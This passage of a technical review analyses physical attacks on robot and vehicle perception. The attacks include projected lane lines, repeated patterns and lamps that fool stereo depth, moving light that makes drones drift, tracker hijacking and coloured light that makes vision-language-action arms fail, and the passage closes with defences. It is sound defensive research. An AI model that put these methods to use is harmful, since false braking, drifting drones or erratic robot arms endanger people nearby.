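| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | A projector beside the track |
| Artificial road image in place of the camera's | 0.342 | The robot's software |
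| Steering commands overwritten | 0.723 | The robot's software |

The projector thus had about the same effect as a white-box attack from inside the robot. It also left processing time and frame rate on the robot's computer close to normal, while a stronger gradient attack with ten steps per frame cut the frame rate by 68.5%.

With 10 trials and the reported spread, the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.36, a wider range than the paper's 0.23 to 0.32. The experiment also had no comparison run with plain white light on the floor, which Nichols and Jasper had shown to matter for projector attacks on classifiers. The researchers recorded steering values but not the robot's path, so it is unclear how far the robot left the track. Steering that swings left and right around the correct path would score as high as steering that leads straight off it.

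A depth sensor would have been little help against the projected lane lines, because real lane lines are flat too. Lidar can distinguish paint from asphalt by the strength of the reflected signal, and projected lines would not show up in that signal. Lines that suddenly appear would also conflict with a stored map, or with a record of where the lane was half a second earlier.

### How repeated patterns mislead stereo cameras

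Depth sensors are a natural check on phantoms, but some depth sensors are themselves cameras. A stereo camera has two lenses a fixed distance apart, called the baseline. A nearby object appears further to the left in the right-hand image than in the left-hand one, and the size of this shift, the disparity, gives the depth:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the depth, $B$ the baseline, $d$ the disparity in pixels and $f$ the focal length, also in pixels. With a baseline of 12 centimetres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface 7 metres away has a disparity of about 17 pixels.

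To find the disparity, the software has to decide which pixel in the right image shows the same point as a given pixel in the left one. Xing, Cao and colleagues, in *DepthVanish* (2025), write this as a search along one image row,

$$d^*(x) = \arg\min_d C(x,d)$$

where the cost $C(x,d)$ measures how different pixel $x$ in the left image is from pixel $x-d$ in the right. On ordinary surfaces one shift fits much better than the rest. On a surface whose pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, many shifts fit equally well:

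$$C(x,d) \approx C(x, d+ns), \quad n = \ldots,-1,0,1,\ldots$$

People can make the same mistake with patterned wallpaper when their two eyes fix on neighbouring copies of a motif, which makes the wall seem closer than it is.

The size of the error follows from the geometry. If the pattern repeats every $w$ centimetres on a surface facing the camera, then $s = fw/Z$, and a match that is wrong by $n$ repeats gives the depth

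$$Z_n = \frac{fB}{d+ns} = Z\,\frac{B}{B+nw}$$

If stripes on a surface 7 metres away repeat every 7 centimetres, a stereo match one repeat too far gives an estimated distance of 4.4 metres, and two repeats too far gives 3.2 metres. A match one repeat off in the other direction gives 16.8 metres. The ratio of estimated to true distance does not depend on the focal length or the true distance. As a car approaches, the disparity and the stripe spacing in the image grow in proportion, so a wrong match stays wrong by the same factor.

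Real stereo software compares small neighbourhoods rather than single pixels, and it prefers depths that change smoothly. At the edge of a striped panel, only the correct shift lines up, and the preference for smoothness can spread the correct depth across the stripes. This probably explains why a simple repeated patch had almost no effect in *DepthVanish*, where the stereo system put the patch at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. Xing and colleagues found that the patch became effective once they left regular gaps between the repeated textures, then optimised the gaps and textures together. Their patches were objects in the scene, not projected light.

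A University of Florida team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The perception system in the vehicle behind estimated that part of the car ahead was closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in neural networks, and reported that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

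The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the cameras, stereo software and patterns differed. The plain squares between a checkerboard's dark ones may also work like the gaps in *DepthVanish*. But the university's announcement gives no distances, light levels or success rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. A photograph published with the announcement shows two researchers holding a large white panel against the back of a car. If the pattern was projected onto that panel, the test used a nearly ideal surface for projection.

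Stripes are easier to project than the colour patterns of SLAP or OPAD because they need only lighter and darker areas, which a projector can produce on almost any matte surface. Many matching algorithms also compare the arrangement of light and dark instead of absolute brightness, so weak contrast may be enough on a surface with little texture. Some depth cameras use the same effect to improve stereo vision. They project infrared dots onto blank walls to give the software something to match, and they arrange the dots irregularly so that no part of the pattern looks like another.

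*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) supports the view that simple patterns are the more general threat. It found that patches computed pixel by pixel for one stereo network, even with access to gradients, transferred poorly to others, and it searched over recognisable visual patterns instead.

Whether a false depth makes a car brake depends on what else the car measures. Suppose a car follows another at a steady 20 metres, and a projector starts casting stripes that repeat every 8 centimetres onto the car ahead. With the 12-centimetre baseline, matching a stripe to its neighbour can make the car ahead appear to be 12 metres away. If the reading jumps within a tenth of a second, the apparent closing speed is 80 metres per second, or 288 km/h. Software that uses only distance would brake. Radar measures relative speed directly and would show zero, and even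 without radar, a check for impossible speeds could reject the jump.

Rampazzi points out that repeated patterns also occur naturally, for example on fences, so the weakness is a safety problem even without an attacker. Her team tested its work in simulation and with a real vehicle on a closed track. The vehicle test showed that the error can trigger a reaction. The danger she describes for drones and ground robots, a sudden manoeuvre or a collision, is an inference from that result.

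### Light aimed at the cameras

An attacker can also shine light straight into a stereo camera to produce false depth readings. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses two light sources side by side, one brighter in the left image and the other brighter in the right. The matching software pairs the two bright spots, although they come from different sources.

The stripe equation also applies here, with the gap between the lamps replacing the repeat. Suppose two lamps stand 30 centimetres apart and 10 metres from a camera with a 12-centimetre baseline. If the left lens records mainly the right-hand lamp and the right lens mainly the left-hand one, the software places a single object at 10 × 12/42, or about 2.9 metres. Lens flare can also create a false object, because reflections between the glass elements put bright discs in different parts of the two images.

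Zhou and colleagues created false depth readings in two commercial stereo cameras from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. The daytime range compares well with that of projector attacks on signs, because light aimed at the lens does not first lose most of its strength on a surface. They also aimed the lights at a commercial drone with obstacle avoidance. Although it combined several sensors, the drone repeatedly stopped in mid-air or drifted away from a nonexistent obstacle. The attack therefore affected the drone's movement as well as its depth readings, and the drone responded as a designer would want it to respond to a real obstacle. A forward-facing lidar or ultrasonic sensor would have detected no obstacle, but many small drones have only cameras facing forward.

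A stereo camera's two lenses are not independent sensors when one light can reach both. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that even a clean second lens may not prevent false depth readings. The researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera so that bright lights left a streak across its image. Where the streak fell, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, while the true surface was 21 metres away. The streak does not appear in the clean image, so those pixels have no correct match, but the software returned a match anyway. The attack requires access to the camera, but any bright lamp in the scene can trigger it.

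### Moving the floor under a drone

Many drones hold their position with a small camera that points at the ground. Software compares successive images and computes the optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture. A common method, named after Lucas and Kanade, assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, which gives one equation per pixel:

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0$$

$I_x$ and $I_y$ are the changes in brightness across the image, $I_t$ is the change over time, and $u$ and $v$ are the unknown motion. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the method assumes that all pixels in a small window move together and finds the motion that fits them best. It works on corners and sharp spots but fails on a blank floor.

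Optical flow measures only relative motion. If the drone moves over the ground at velocity $V$ and the visible pattern slides along the ground at velocity $p$, the drone's estimate of its own speed is

$$\hat{V} = V - p$$

A drone trying to hover adjusts its motors until its estimated velocity $\hat{V}$ is zero. This happens when its true velocity $V$ equals the pattern's velocity $p$, so the drone drifts with the pattern while its software estimates that it is stationary.

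Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, created false motion by moving light on the ground. They first simulated the effect on the Lucas-Kanade method, then tested it on two small drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and an ArduCopter, and both followed the false motion. Bright spots on a plain floor give the software sharper features than the floor does, so the light need not cover every real mark. Newer drones often combine several cameras, but the geometry is the same, so a drone that relies on one downward camera indoors is still open to this error.

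In this attack, a perception error leads to movement almost immediately, because the flow estimate goes straight into the controller that holds the drone in place. Other sensors can reveal the error to different degrees. Satellite positioning would show the drift outdoors but rarely works inside buildings. Accelerometers would register the drone starting to move just as the camera data indicate that it has stopped. But they can't detect motion at a constant speed, and small errors in their readings add up within seconds, which is why the drone needs the camera. A sideways-facing camera would show the drift against the walls, unless a pattern also moves across them.

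### Pulling a tracker off its object

An attack on the tracker gives a real object the wrong position. Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, attacked Siamese trackers, which keep an image of the object and compare it with an area around its last known position. The comparison gives a map of match scores:

$$S = \varphi(\text{template}) \star \varphi(\text{search area})$$

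The same network $\varphi$ turns both images into features, and $\star$ slides one set of features over the other to score each position. The tracker then lowers the scores of positions far from the last one, because objects rarely move far between frames, and moves its box to the position with the highest remaining score.

The attack works in small steps because the tracker penalizes matches far from the object's old position. In a simplified example, scores run from 0 to 1, the true object scores 0.90, and the penalty multiplies each score by a factor that falls smoothly from 1 at the old position to 0 at the edge of the search area. A false match a third of the way out keeps 75% of its score, so it would need a raw score of 1.2 to win, which is impossible. A false match a tenth of the way out keeps 98%, so a raw score of 0.93 is enough. The search area then moves with the box, and the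 next step starts from the new position. After enough steps, the real object lies outside the search area and the tracker can no longer find it.

The method, AttrackZone, finds surfaces near the object that could carry a pattern that produces such a false match, and a projector then puts the pattern there. The pattern must be computed, unlike a phantom, but it does not need to make an object disappear or change its label. Muller's team reports that the attack succeeded 92% of the time across digital and physical tests and took between 0.3 and 3 seconds on average. The attacker's goals included moving a vehicle's box out of the path of the car behind, which could then fail to brake, and hiding a person who walks into a restricted area from a security camera.

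These figures measure how often boxes moved as the attacker intended. Whether a moved box leads to a car collision depends on the rest of the system, because a detector that still detects the vehicle ahead may start a new track within a few frames, and radar or lidar would keep reporting an object at the original distance. A security camera usually has no radar or lidar alongside it, and its tracker's output may be the only record of where the person went.

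## What happens to robot arms and navigating robots

When a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot arm without a separate detector, tracker or planner, the effect of an attack can be seen only in what the arm does. Most tests of such attacks have been in simulation. The tests on real arms described below used between 10 and 100 trials per condition, few enough that chance could affect the results.

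### From a disturbed image to a wrong movement

At each step, OpenVLA outputs seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that the model picks each shift and rotation from 256 evenly spaced values. Neighbouring values are so close that swapping one for the next hardly changes the arm's movement. A robot can therefore still finish its task after picking a neighbouring value, whereas a classifier has failed once it picks the wrong label. To make the robot fail, an attack has to cause large errors, or small ones that add up.

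Whether small errors add up depends on how well the arm corrects itself. Suppose a disturbed image shifts every movement by $b$, and the model removes a fraction $k$ of the accumulated error $e_t$ at each step:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b$$

With $b$ = 2 millimetres and $k$ = 0.1, the error levels off at 2 centimetres. With no correction ($k$ = 0), it reaches 20 centimetres after 100 steps. The arm may also stray into positions that its training demonstrations never covered, where the model's movements make the error worse. With $k$ = −0.02, for example, the error reaches about 62 centimetres after 100 steps.

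Even the 2-centimetre error can ruin a grasp, because a gripper that opens to 85 millimetres has only 12.5 millimetres to spare on each side of a 60-millimetre block. An attack can also reduce $k$, because the model corrects its errors using the same cameras that the attacker disturbs. For example, a lamp that makes a cup hard to find both adds an error and weakens the correction.

Many newer models also correct their movements less often. The versions of SmolVLA and π0.5 that Watanabe and colleagues tested predict 50 movements at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of motion at 30 movements per second. If the arm carries out all 50 before the model processes another image, one bad image affects the arm's motion for that long.

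Some of the patches that Wang and colleagues computed looked like the joints of a robot arm. The team suspects that the models, trained mostly on one kind of robot filmed from a few angles, came to rely on the arm's appearance. If a model mistakes a patch for part of the arm, it may keep correcting a position error that does not exist.

The timing of an error also matters, because an arm that reaches slightly wide may still have time to recover, whereas a missed grasp spoils the rest of the task. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed surface textures for the objects that an arm handles, giving more weight to the moments when the camera images were changing fastest. In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 during the reach, 0.90 during the grasp and 0.32 while the arm carried the object. Textures computed with such weights made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of its simulated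 tasks, compared with 82.1% when every moment counted equally.

An error may also affect a movement the task does not need. One of Wang's patches was meant to stop the gripper from rotating about one axis, but the robot still picked up a bowl and put it in place because the task did not require that rotation.

### Measuring how far an arm strays

The task success rate treats an arm that stops short of a cup the same as one that sweeps across the table. Trajectory error separates them by measuring the distance between the gripper's path in normal conditions and its path under attack. If $P_t$ and $P'_t$ are the two positions at step $t$, the average over $T$ steps is

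$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|P_t - P'_t\|_2$$

The largest single distance is also useful, because it indicates whether the arm could hit something outside its normal working area.

Trajectory error compares positions at the same moment, so a delay alone can produce an error. An arm moving along the correct path at 20 centimetres per second, but half a second late, would have an error of 10 centimetres. Watanabe's team also computed the measure only for trials that succeeded in normal light and failed under attack. Their figures therefore describe how far the arm strayed when it failed, not how often it failed.

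Errors in single movements are a poor substitute for measuring how often a robot fails its tasks. Wang's team measured the error in each movement as a share of the largest error possible. In simulation, one kind of patch caused an error of 31.9%, and the robot failed 52.7% of its tasks on average across four groups of tasks. Another kind caused a smaller error of 26.7%, but the robot failed 71.2% of its tasks. Without a patch, it failed 23.5%.

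### A projector against four models

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of projected light on VLAs. They tested eight attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, against OpenVLA, its later version OpenVLA-OFT, and two versions of π0. The camera attacks used projected light, lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. The attacker needed no access to the models.

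To simulate the projector, the team projected images onto a white background, recorded them, and overlaid the recordings semi-transparently on the robot's camera images. At the strongest setting, the recordings had a weight of 0.9 in the combined image. The simulated tasks came from LIBERO's four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

The real robot was a Franka Panda arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. The team fine-tuned each model on an hour of demonstrations of a single task, picking up and placing a block. The simulation figures in the table are averages over the four LIBERO groups.

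| Model | Simulation, no attack | Simulation, strong projection | Real arm, no attack | Real arm, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 39.3% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.3% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 84.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues report a "strong alignment" between simulation and the real arm, but for the projector this holds only for OpenVLA. In simulation, strong projection left π0 within 4 percentage points of its normal success rate on three groups of tasks, and lowered its success rate from 85.2% to 77.0% on the long tasks. On the real arm, π0 failed nine out of ten times.

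Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty, but not enough to explain this difference. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate $p$ observed in $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

One success in ten trials is consistent with a true success rate of 2% to 40%, and ten out of ten with 72% to 100%. These ranges don't overlap, so the projector's effect on π0 is clear. In simulation, π0's lowest success rate under strong projection was 77%. If its true rate under the projector had been that high, one success or none would occur in about one of every 70,000 sets of ten trials.

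The evidence for OpenVLA is weaker because it succeeded in only five of its ten trials without an attack. If the projector had no effect, there would be about a 1.6% chance of all five successes falling in those ten trials. The results are also not enough to rank the models under attack, since the difference between zero and one success in ten trials is too small.

The attacks also ranked differently in simulation and on the real arm. Projection was one of the mildest attacks in simulation, where task success averaged over all models and task groups was 77% under strong projection and 43% under strong ultrasound blur, which exploits a camera's image stabilisation. On the real arm, the four models together completed 2 of 40 trials under projection and 1 of 40 under blur, compared with 33 of 40 without an attack.

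Lu's team saw the arm drop objects, hit its surroundings, grasp the wrong object and move erratically, but did not report which attacks caused which failures.

### What a transparent overlay leaves out

The simulated projection replaces each pixel value $I$ in the covered area with a mixture of $I$ and the pasted picture $W$:

$$I' = (1-t)\,I + t\,W$$

where $t$ is the weight. In one respect this exaggerates the attack. With $t$ = 0.9, a pixel value of 180 under a part of the picture with value 40 becomes 54, so a dark part of the picture can hide an object. No projected pattern could darken that pixel in this way.

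In other respects the overlay is too weak, because it omits several effects of real projection. It stays in one place in the image, like a mark on the lens. Real projected light stays on the table, so its image in the gripper camera grows and shifts as the arm descends. The gripper also passes through the beam, catching part of the pattern and casting a shadow on the rest. Stray light brightens areas outside the projected picture, and the camera may respond by changing its exposure for the whole image.

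The models may also explain part of the difference. LIBERO tasks use a limited set of scenes, so a model can learn what to do in each one. When Lu's team replaced the instruction with the word "None", OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of the Object tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that the π0 models may have memorised which movements go with which scenes and instructions. A robot that has memorised a movement relies less on its cameras. The models on the real arm had only an hour of demonstrations, probably all recorded under similar lighting.

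The experiment does not separate these explanations. The team reports neither the projector's brightness nor the ambient light, so readers cannot compare the projector's share of the light with that in SLAP. The real trials also did not include a plain white projection as a control. The results show that projected light can stop a real VLA from doing its task, but they do not show whether the choice of picture mattered.

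### One coloured lamp

Watanabe and colleagues' method, FLARE (Framework for Lighting Adversarial Robustness Evaluation), shines a single-colour spotlight on the robot's workspace instead of projecting a picture. An ordinary projector could do the same by showing a plain coloured disc. The attacker chooses the light's hue, saturation, brightness value and intensity, the lamp's height and the beam's width. The lamp always points at the centre of the workspace, and its settings stay the same in every trial.

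FLARE searches for these settings without access to the model's internals. For each candidate $\theta$, a simulated robot attempts five tasks. The score for each attempt combines the average deviation, the deviation at the end, and a flag $F$ that equals 1 if the task failed:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|P_t - P'_t\|_2 + 2\,\|P_T - P'_T\|_2 + 5F$$

The search program tries 300 candidate settings, the first 50 chosen at random. It divides the settings it has tried into better and worse ones, then draws new candidates from regions where the better ones are more common. The search took between 4 and 14 hours on one graphics card.

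The table shows SmolVLA's results in simulation, with 500 attempts per condition. For the random lamp, the program drew new settings at random for every attempt.

| LIBERO tasks | Success, normal light | Success, random lamp | Success, optimised lamp | Average deviation, random lamp | Average deviation, optimised lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 12.0 cm | 22.3 cm |
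| Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 18.3 cm | 29.1 cm |
| Long | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 18.5 cm | 36.3 cm |

The optimised lamp produced the largest single deviation, 115.5 centimetres on a long task. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the Spatial tasks, from 64.8% to 11.2% on the Object tasks and from 54.8% to 10.4% on the long tasks.

The real tests used a small six-joint arm, with one camera on the gripper and another in front of the arm. The team generated several candidate lamps in simulation, limited to red, green and blue, and kept the one that worked best on the real arm. In the pick-and-place results reported earlier, where the arm put a red ball into a black bin, that lamp cut the success rate to 0% for SmolVLA and 25% for π0.5. With 40 trials per condition, the 95% interval for SmolVLA under the lamp is 0% to 8.8%, and both drops are far too large to be chance.

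In a harder task, the arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball according to the instruction. Under a coloured lamp, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 78.8% to 21.3% and π0.5's from 47.5% to 18.8%, over 80 trials per condition. Most of the added failures were something other than picking the wrong ball. The published percentages imply that π0.5's wrong-ball picks fell from 35 to 23 under the lamp, while its other failures rose from 7 to 42.

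### An attack, or a model that generalises poorly?

Most of the damage in FLARE's simulations did not require the search. On the Spatial tasks, a random lamp cut SmolVLA's success rate from 81.2% to 15.4% on average, and the optimised lamp cut it to zero. On the Object tasks, the random lamp accounted for more than nine tenths of the loss. An attacker who tried a few random lamps and kept the most damaging one would probably close much of the remaining gap, because the random figures average over many lamps, some presumably harmless.

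Other results support the same reading. When Watanabe's team converted the camera images to greyscale, SmolVLA's success rate fell to 0% on the Spatial and long tasks and to 10% on the Object tasks, although a person could easily do such tasks from a black-and-white picture. When the team removed each term of the score in turn, the success rate on the Object tasks was 0% every time, and the size of the deviations changed only slightly. All the tests had shadows and reflections, which the simulator's training images lacked. The model coped with them in normal light, so they cannot explain the failures on their own.

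The researchers attribute the failures more to poor generalisation than to the sophistication of the attack. They cite earlier tests in which four leading VLAs succeeded at least 90% of the time on LIBERO but almost never after small changes to the tasks or to the position of objects. Retraining with varied brightness and saturation, a method they call ChromaGuard, removed much of the weakness.

Optimisation does matter in some attacks on the same kind of robot. In simulated tests in *One Patch, Many Policies*, π0 completed 93% of its tasks with no patch, 76% with a random patch and 24% with an optimised one. The random patch lowered the success rate by 17 points, and optimisation lowered it by another 52. For the lamp, the proportions were roughly reversed. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with textured objects. OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the Spatial tasks with the original objects,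 at most 24.4% with the objects repainted in plain colours, and 95.8% with the optimised texture. A patch or a repainted object leaves most of the image unchanged, while a coloured lamp can alter almost all of it.

FLARE thus mainly demonstrates poor generalisation, which an attacker can exploit at almost no cost. This makes the danger greater, because a coloured work light or a shop display could cause the same failures by accident. Poor generalisation also means that a robot's low success rate under a lamp or projector is weak evidence of the quality of the attacker's pattern, unless the study also tests random light. Neither Watanabe's real-world tests nor those of Lu and colleagues included random light.

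### House lights and navigating robots

A navigating robot has more chances to recover than an arm, because a wrong turn in a corridor usually does no lasting damage. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could make such robots fail by controlling only the brightness of a home's lights. Their agents use camera images to follow written instructions, such as to find a certain kind of object. All tests ran in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor scenes.

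The attacks targeted two agents, SPOC and FLaRe. The FLaRe agent is unrelated to Watanabe's FLARE lamp attack. The three tasks were finding an object, finding and picking up an object, and visiting every room.

The static attack, SILA, looks for one brightness level that stays the same throughout a task. At each round, the program runs the whole task at a slightly higher and a slightly lower brightness, and usually moves towards whichever did more harm. It measures harm by the robot's distance from its goal $G$, with later steps counting more:

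$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\,\|p_t - G\|_2$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$. The reasoning is that robots can often correct early mistakes but not late ones, such as stopping in the wrong place. The weighting itself helped little. For FLaRe, it raised the attack success rate by 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points compared with counting all steps equally.

The dynamic attack, DILA, starts from the brightness that SILA found and switches the lights on and off. Before each step, it computes which way the robot would face next if the lights stayed as they are and if they were switched. It switches them if that would turn the robot further from its goal.

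The table shows how often each attack made the agent fail at tasks it had completed in normal light.

| Agent and task | Random brightness | SILA | SILA with randomly timed switches | SILA with DILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.2% | 60.4% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| SPOC, find and pick up | 75.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.8% | 52.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
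| FLaRe, find and pick up | 17.3% | 68.8% | 74.3% | 93.6% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.1% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 74.8% |

The comparison with random brightness favours SILA, because the random baseline tests one brightness per task, while SILA tests two per round and stops as soon as one makes the agent fail. If a random brightness makes SPOC fail to find the object 23.2% of the time, four independent random attempts would produce at least one failure 65% of the time, which is more than SILA achieved. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some tasks are harder than others, but much of SILA's advantage may come from making more attempts.

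The agents may also fail by chance, even when nothing has changed. Based on the published rates, SPOC appears to have completed 99 object-search tasks in normal light in one row of the results and 106 in another, which suggests that its normal performance varied between runs. Li and colleagues did not report how often an agent failed a second attempt at the same task in normal light. SPOC's rates for finding and picking up an object are all multiples of one eighth, so they probably come from only a few tasks.

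Switching the light at moments chosen by DILA raised the failure rate by 1 to 19 percentage points over the same number of switches at random times, except where both had already reached 100%. In some cases, the number of switches mattered more than their timing. With three switches per task, SPOC failed to find the object 65.1% of the time, only slightly more than with steady light. With unlimited switches, it failed 96.2% of the time, and its average number of steps rose from 115 to 234. Switching the light off in these tests reduced its intensity to zero, so part of the effect comes from a camera-guided robot moving in the dark.

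An attacker in a real home would also need to predict the robot's next movement from its exact position under each of two kinds of light. In a simulator, this takes two runs of the model. In a home, it would require a copy of the agent, a good model of the rooms and live information about the robot's position. Residents would notice the lights repeatedly switching on and off. The steady-light attack is easier to carry out, but its advantage over chance is less certain.

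### A triangle of light

The lamp and house-light attacks change the whole scene, while *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* uses a single coloured triangle. The attack targets vision-language models, which relate images to text but do not produce movements. These models are relevant to robots because VLAs are built from them.

Nine numbers describe the triangle: the centre and radius of a circle, three colour values, and three angles that place the corners on the circle. The radius is at most a fifth of the image's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most about 5% of a square image. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random triangles, combines and alters the ones that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds.

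The team tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with short descriptions, on 300 photographs. In the digital tests, the program blended the triangle into each photograph at 50% transparency.

| CLIP version | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy with triangle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 11% |

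The altered photographs also misled models that answer questions about images. As judged by GPT-4, the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 64% to 26% for LLaVA-1.6. Several of these models use the image encoder that the team attacked, so the attacker had a copy of an important part of the target.

The comparison doesn't include a randomly placed triangle. An earlier method that imitates natural patches of light lowered CLIP's accuracy by at most 3 points, which suggests that not all light has this effect. But a triangle at 50% transparency may hide part of a small object wherever it lands.

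For the physical tests, the team put a coloured transparent sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a flashlight, then filmed objects with a phone on a tripod for five to seven seconds. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others misidentified a backpack as a vase. The study reports success rates for individual videos but no overall rate for the physical tests.

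The order of the models also changed. In the digital tests, EVA-CLIP was the most resistant and OpenAI CLIP the weakest, but OpenAI CLIP resisted the real triangle better than EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP did. The likely reasons for the change are similar to those for the simulated projector, since the digital triangle replaces half of each pixel's value and a flashlight can only add to it. The small number of real objects may also have favoured one model over another.

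The study did not use a robot. A robot that misclassifies a backpack as a vase could still drive around it, but the risk is greater when the robot has to choose an object by name.

### Printed patches on simulated and real arms

Printed patches lose much of their effect when moved from the simulator to a real arm, whereas projected light did more damage in reality than in Lu's simulation. A simulator can reproduce a printed patch fairly well because the patch keeps its colours under changing light and takes up a known part of the image. The patch still loses effect because the optimisation fits it closely to the simulator's images, and the real camera records slightly different ones.

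Wang's team reported the first of these comparisons in 2024, using patches that covered 5% of the image to attack the OpenVLA model. Patches computed from simulated tasks made the model fail 100% of the time in several simulated tests. For the real test, the team placed a patch computed from recordings of real robots in view of a Universal Robots UR10e arm. The arm failed in 43% of 100 trials, on tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright. The team compares this with a failure rate of 85.9% in simulation.

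The gap is probably smaller than these two numbers suggest. The 85.9% comes from Spatial, the LIBERO group where the patch worked best. Across all four groups, the failure rate with the same patch averaged 57%. That includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway, since it failed 23.5% of the time without a patch. The real test counted only tasks that the arm could normally complete. If the patch never turned a failure into a success, the simulated robot failed (57 − 23.5)/(100 − 23.5), or about 44%, of the tasks it would have completed without the patch. This is almost the same as the real result. The tasks differed, so the close match is partly luck, but the patch may have lost little of its effect on the real arm.

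Chen's team found a clearer drop in effectiveness with a patch of the same kind. In simulation, the patch made the robot fail every time when the camera and objects stayed where they had been during optimisation. The failure rate fell to 67.4% when the team moved the camera and to 63.4% when they rotated the objects. On a real Franka arm with one camera, the failure rate was between 40.8% and 50.8%, depending on where the objects stood.

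Adding EOT to the optimisation raised the real failure rate to between 49.8% and 56.6%. Each condition had 100 trials per task, so the rates are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way and the gain may be partly chance. Chen's own method wraps the pattern around the whole object, so the camera sees part of it from every side. Objects 3D-printed this way caused failure rates of 66.8% to 67.6% on the real arm and 80.8% to 88.1% in simulation.

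A patch's position on the table also affects how often the robot fails. *One Patch, Many Policies* tested a 25-centimetre square patch in simulation. π0 completed 24% of its tasks when the patch lay beneath the object the arm had to pick up, 50% when it lay in the centre of the table and 77% when it lay at the lower right.

In tasks with two objects, the researchers moved the patch beneath the second one. Five models together completed only 10 of 300 attempts, but in 87% of the failed attempts they had already handled the first object correctly. The patch was probably most harmful when the gripper camera came close and the pattern filled more of its view. A projector could move such a pattern from one object to the next without anyone touching the table, though it could not reproduce the dark parts.

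## Defences and what they cost

Most published defences either look for signs of an attack in the camera image or train the model to work despite it. Others compare the camera with another sensor, or limit the damage that a misled robot can do. These defences may take computing time, raise false alarms, reduce accuracy in ordinary conditions or slow the robot's work.

A defence that stops known attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the pattern to get past it. Researchers therefore need to test against both. Of the eight papers on defences for self-driving cars that Shen and colleagues reviewed, only three included a test against an adaptive attacker, and only two proposed a defence that adds almost nothing to the computing load.

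### Finding a small, decisive region

A printed patch that works in any scene has to influence the classifier strongly wherever it appears. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, use that influence to find it:

1. A method called Grad-CAM maps the parts of the image that contribute most to the label.
2. The program makes similar maps for other labels that fit parts of the image and subtracts them, which removes ordinary objects from the suspicious region.
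3. It pastes the region onto clean test images and counts how many of them then get the suspicious label.
4. It pastes noise of the same shape onto those images and records the classifier's confidence. A large region can change labels just by hiding the object, and noise would then do the same.
5. It compares both results with those of ordinary images and flags the image if they fall outside the usual range.

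SentiNet flagged 96.22% of attacked images on average and passed 95.36% of clean ones. On a moving robot processing 30 images per second, wrongly flagging the other 4.64% would cause more than one false alarm a second. SentiNet is also slow because it pastes each suspicious region onto test images, and 100 test images require 200 runs of the classifier per region.

Chou's team tested the defence against seven attacks by an adversary who knew its design. They found that a patch could escape detection only by losing so much influence that it no longer worked on most images.

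That argument holds for small patterns that work anywhere. SLAP's projection covers a whole stop sign, and the sign fills most of the small image that a sign classifier receives. Pasted onto another image, a region that large hides nearly everything, so noise does about as much damage and the pattern resembles a large ordinary object. Lovisotto and colleagues found that SentiNet missed 93% to 100% of attacked frames, depending on the network and the light, and about 96% on average, although they had not designed the patterns to avoid it. They replaced Grad-CAM, whose maps were too coarse for these images, with a finer mapping method.

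SentiNet would probably not help against phantoms either, because a picture of a stop sign influences the classifier in the same way as a real one.

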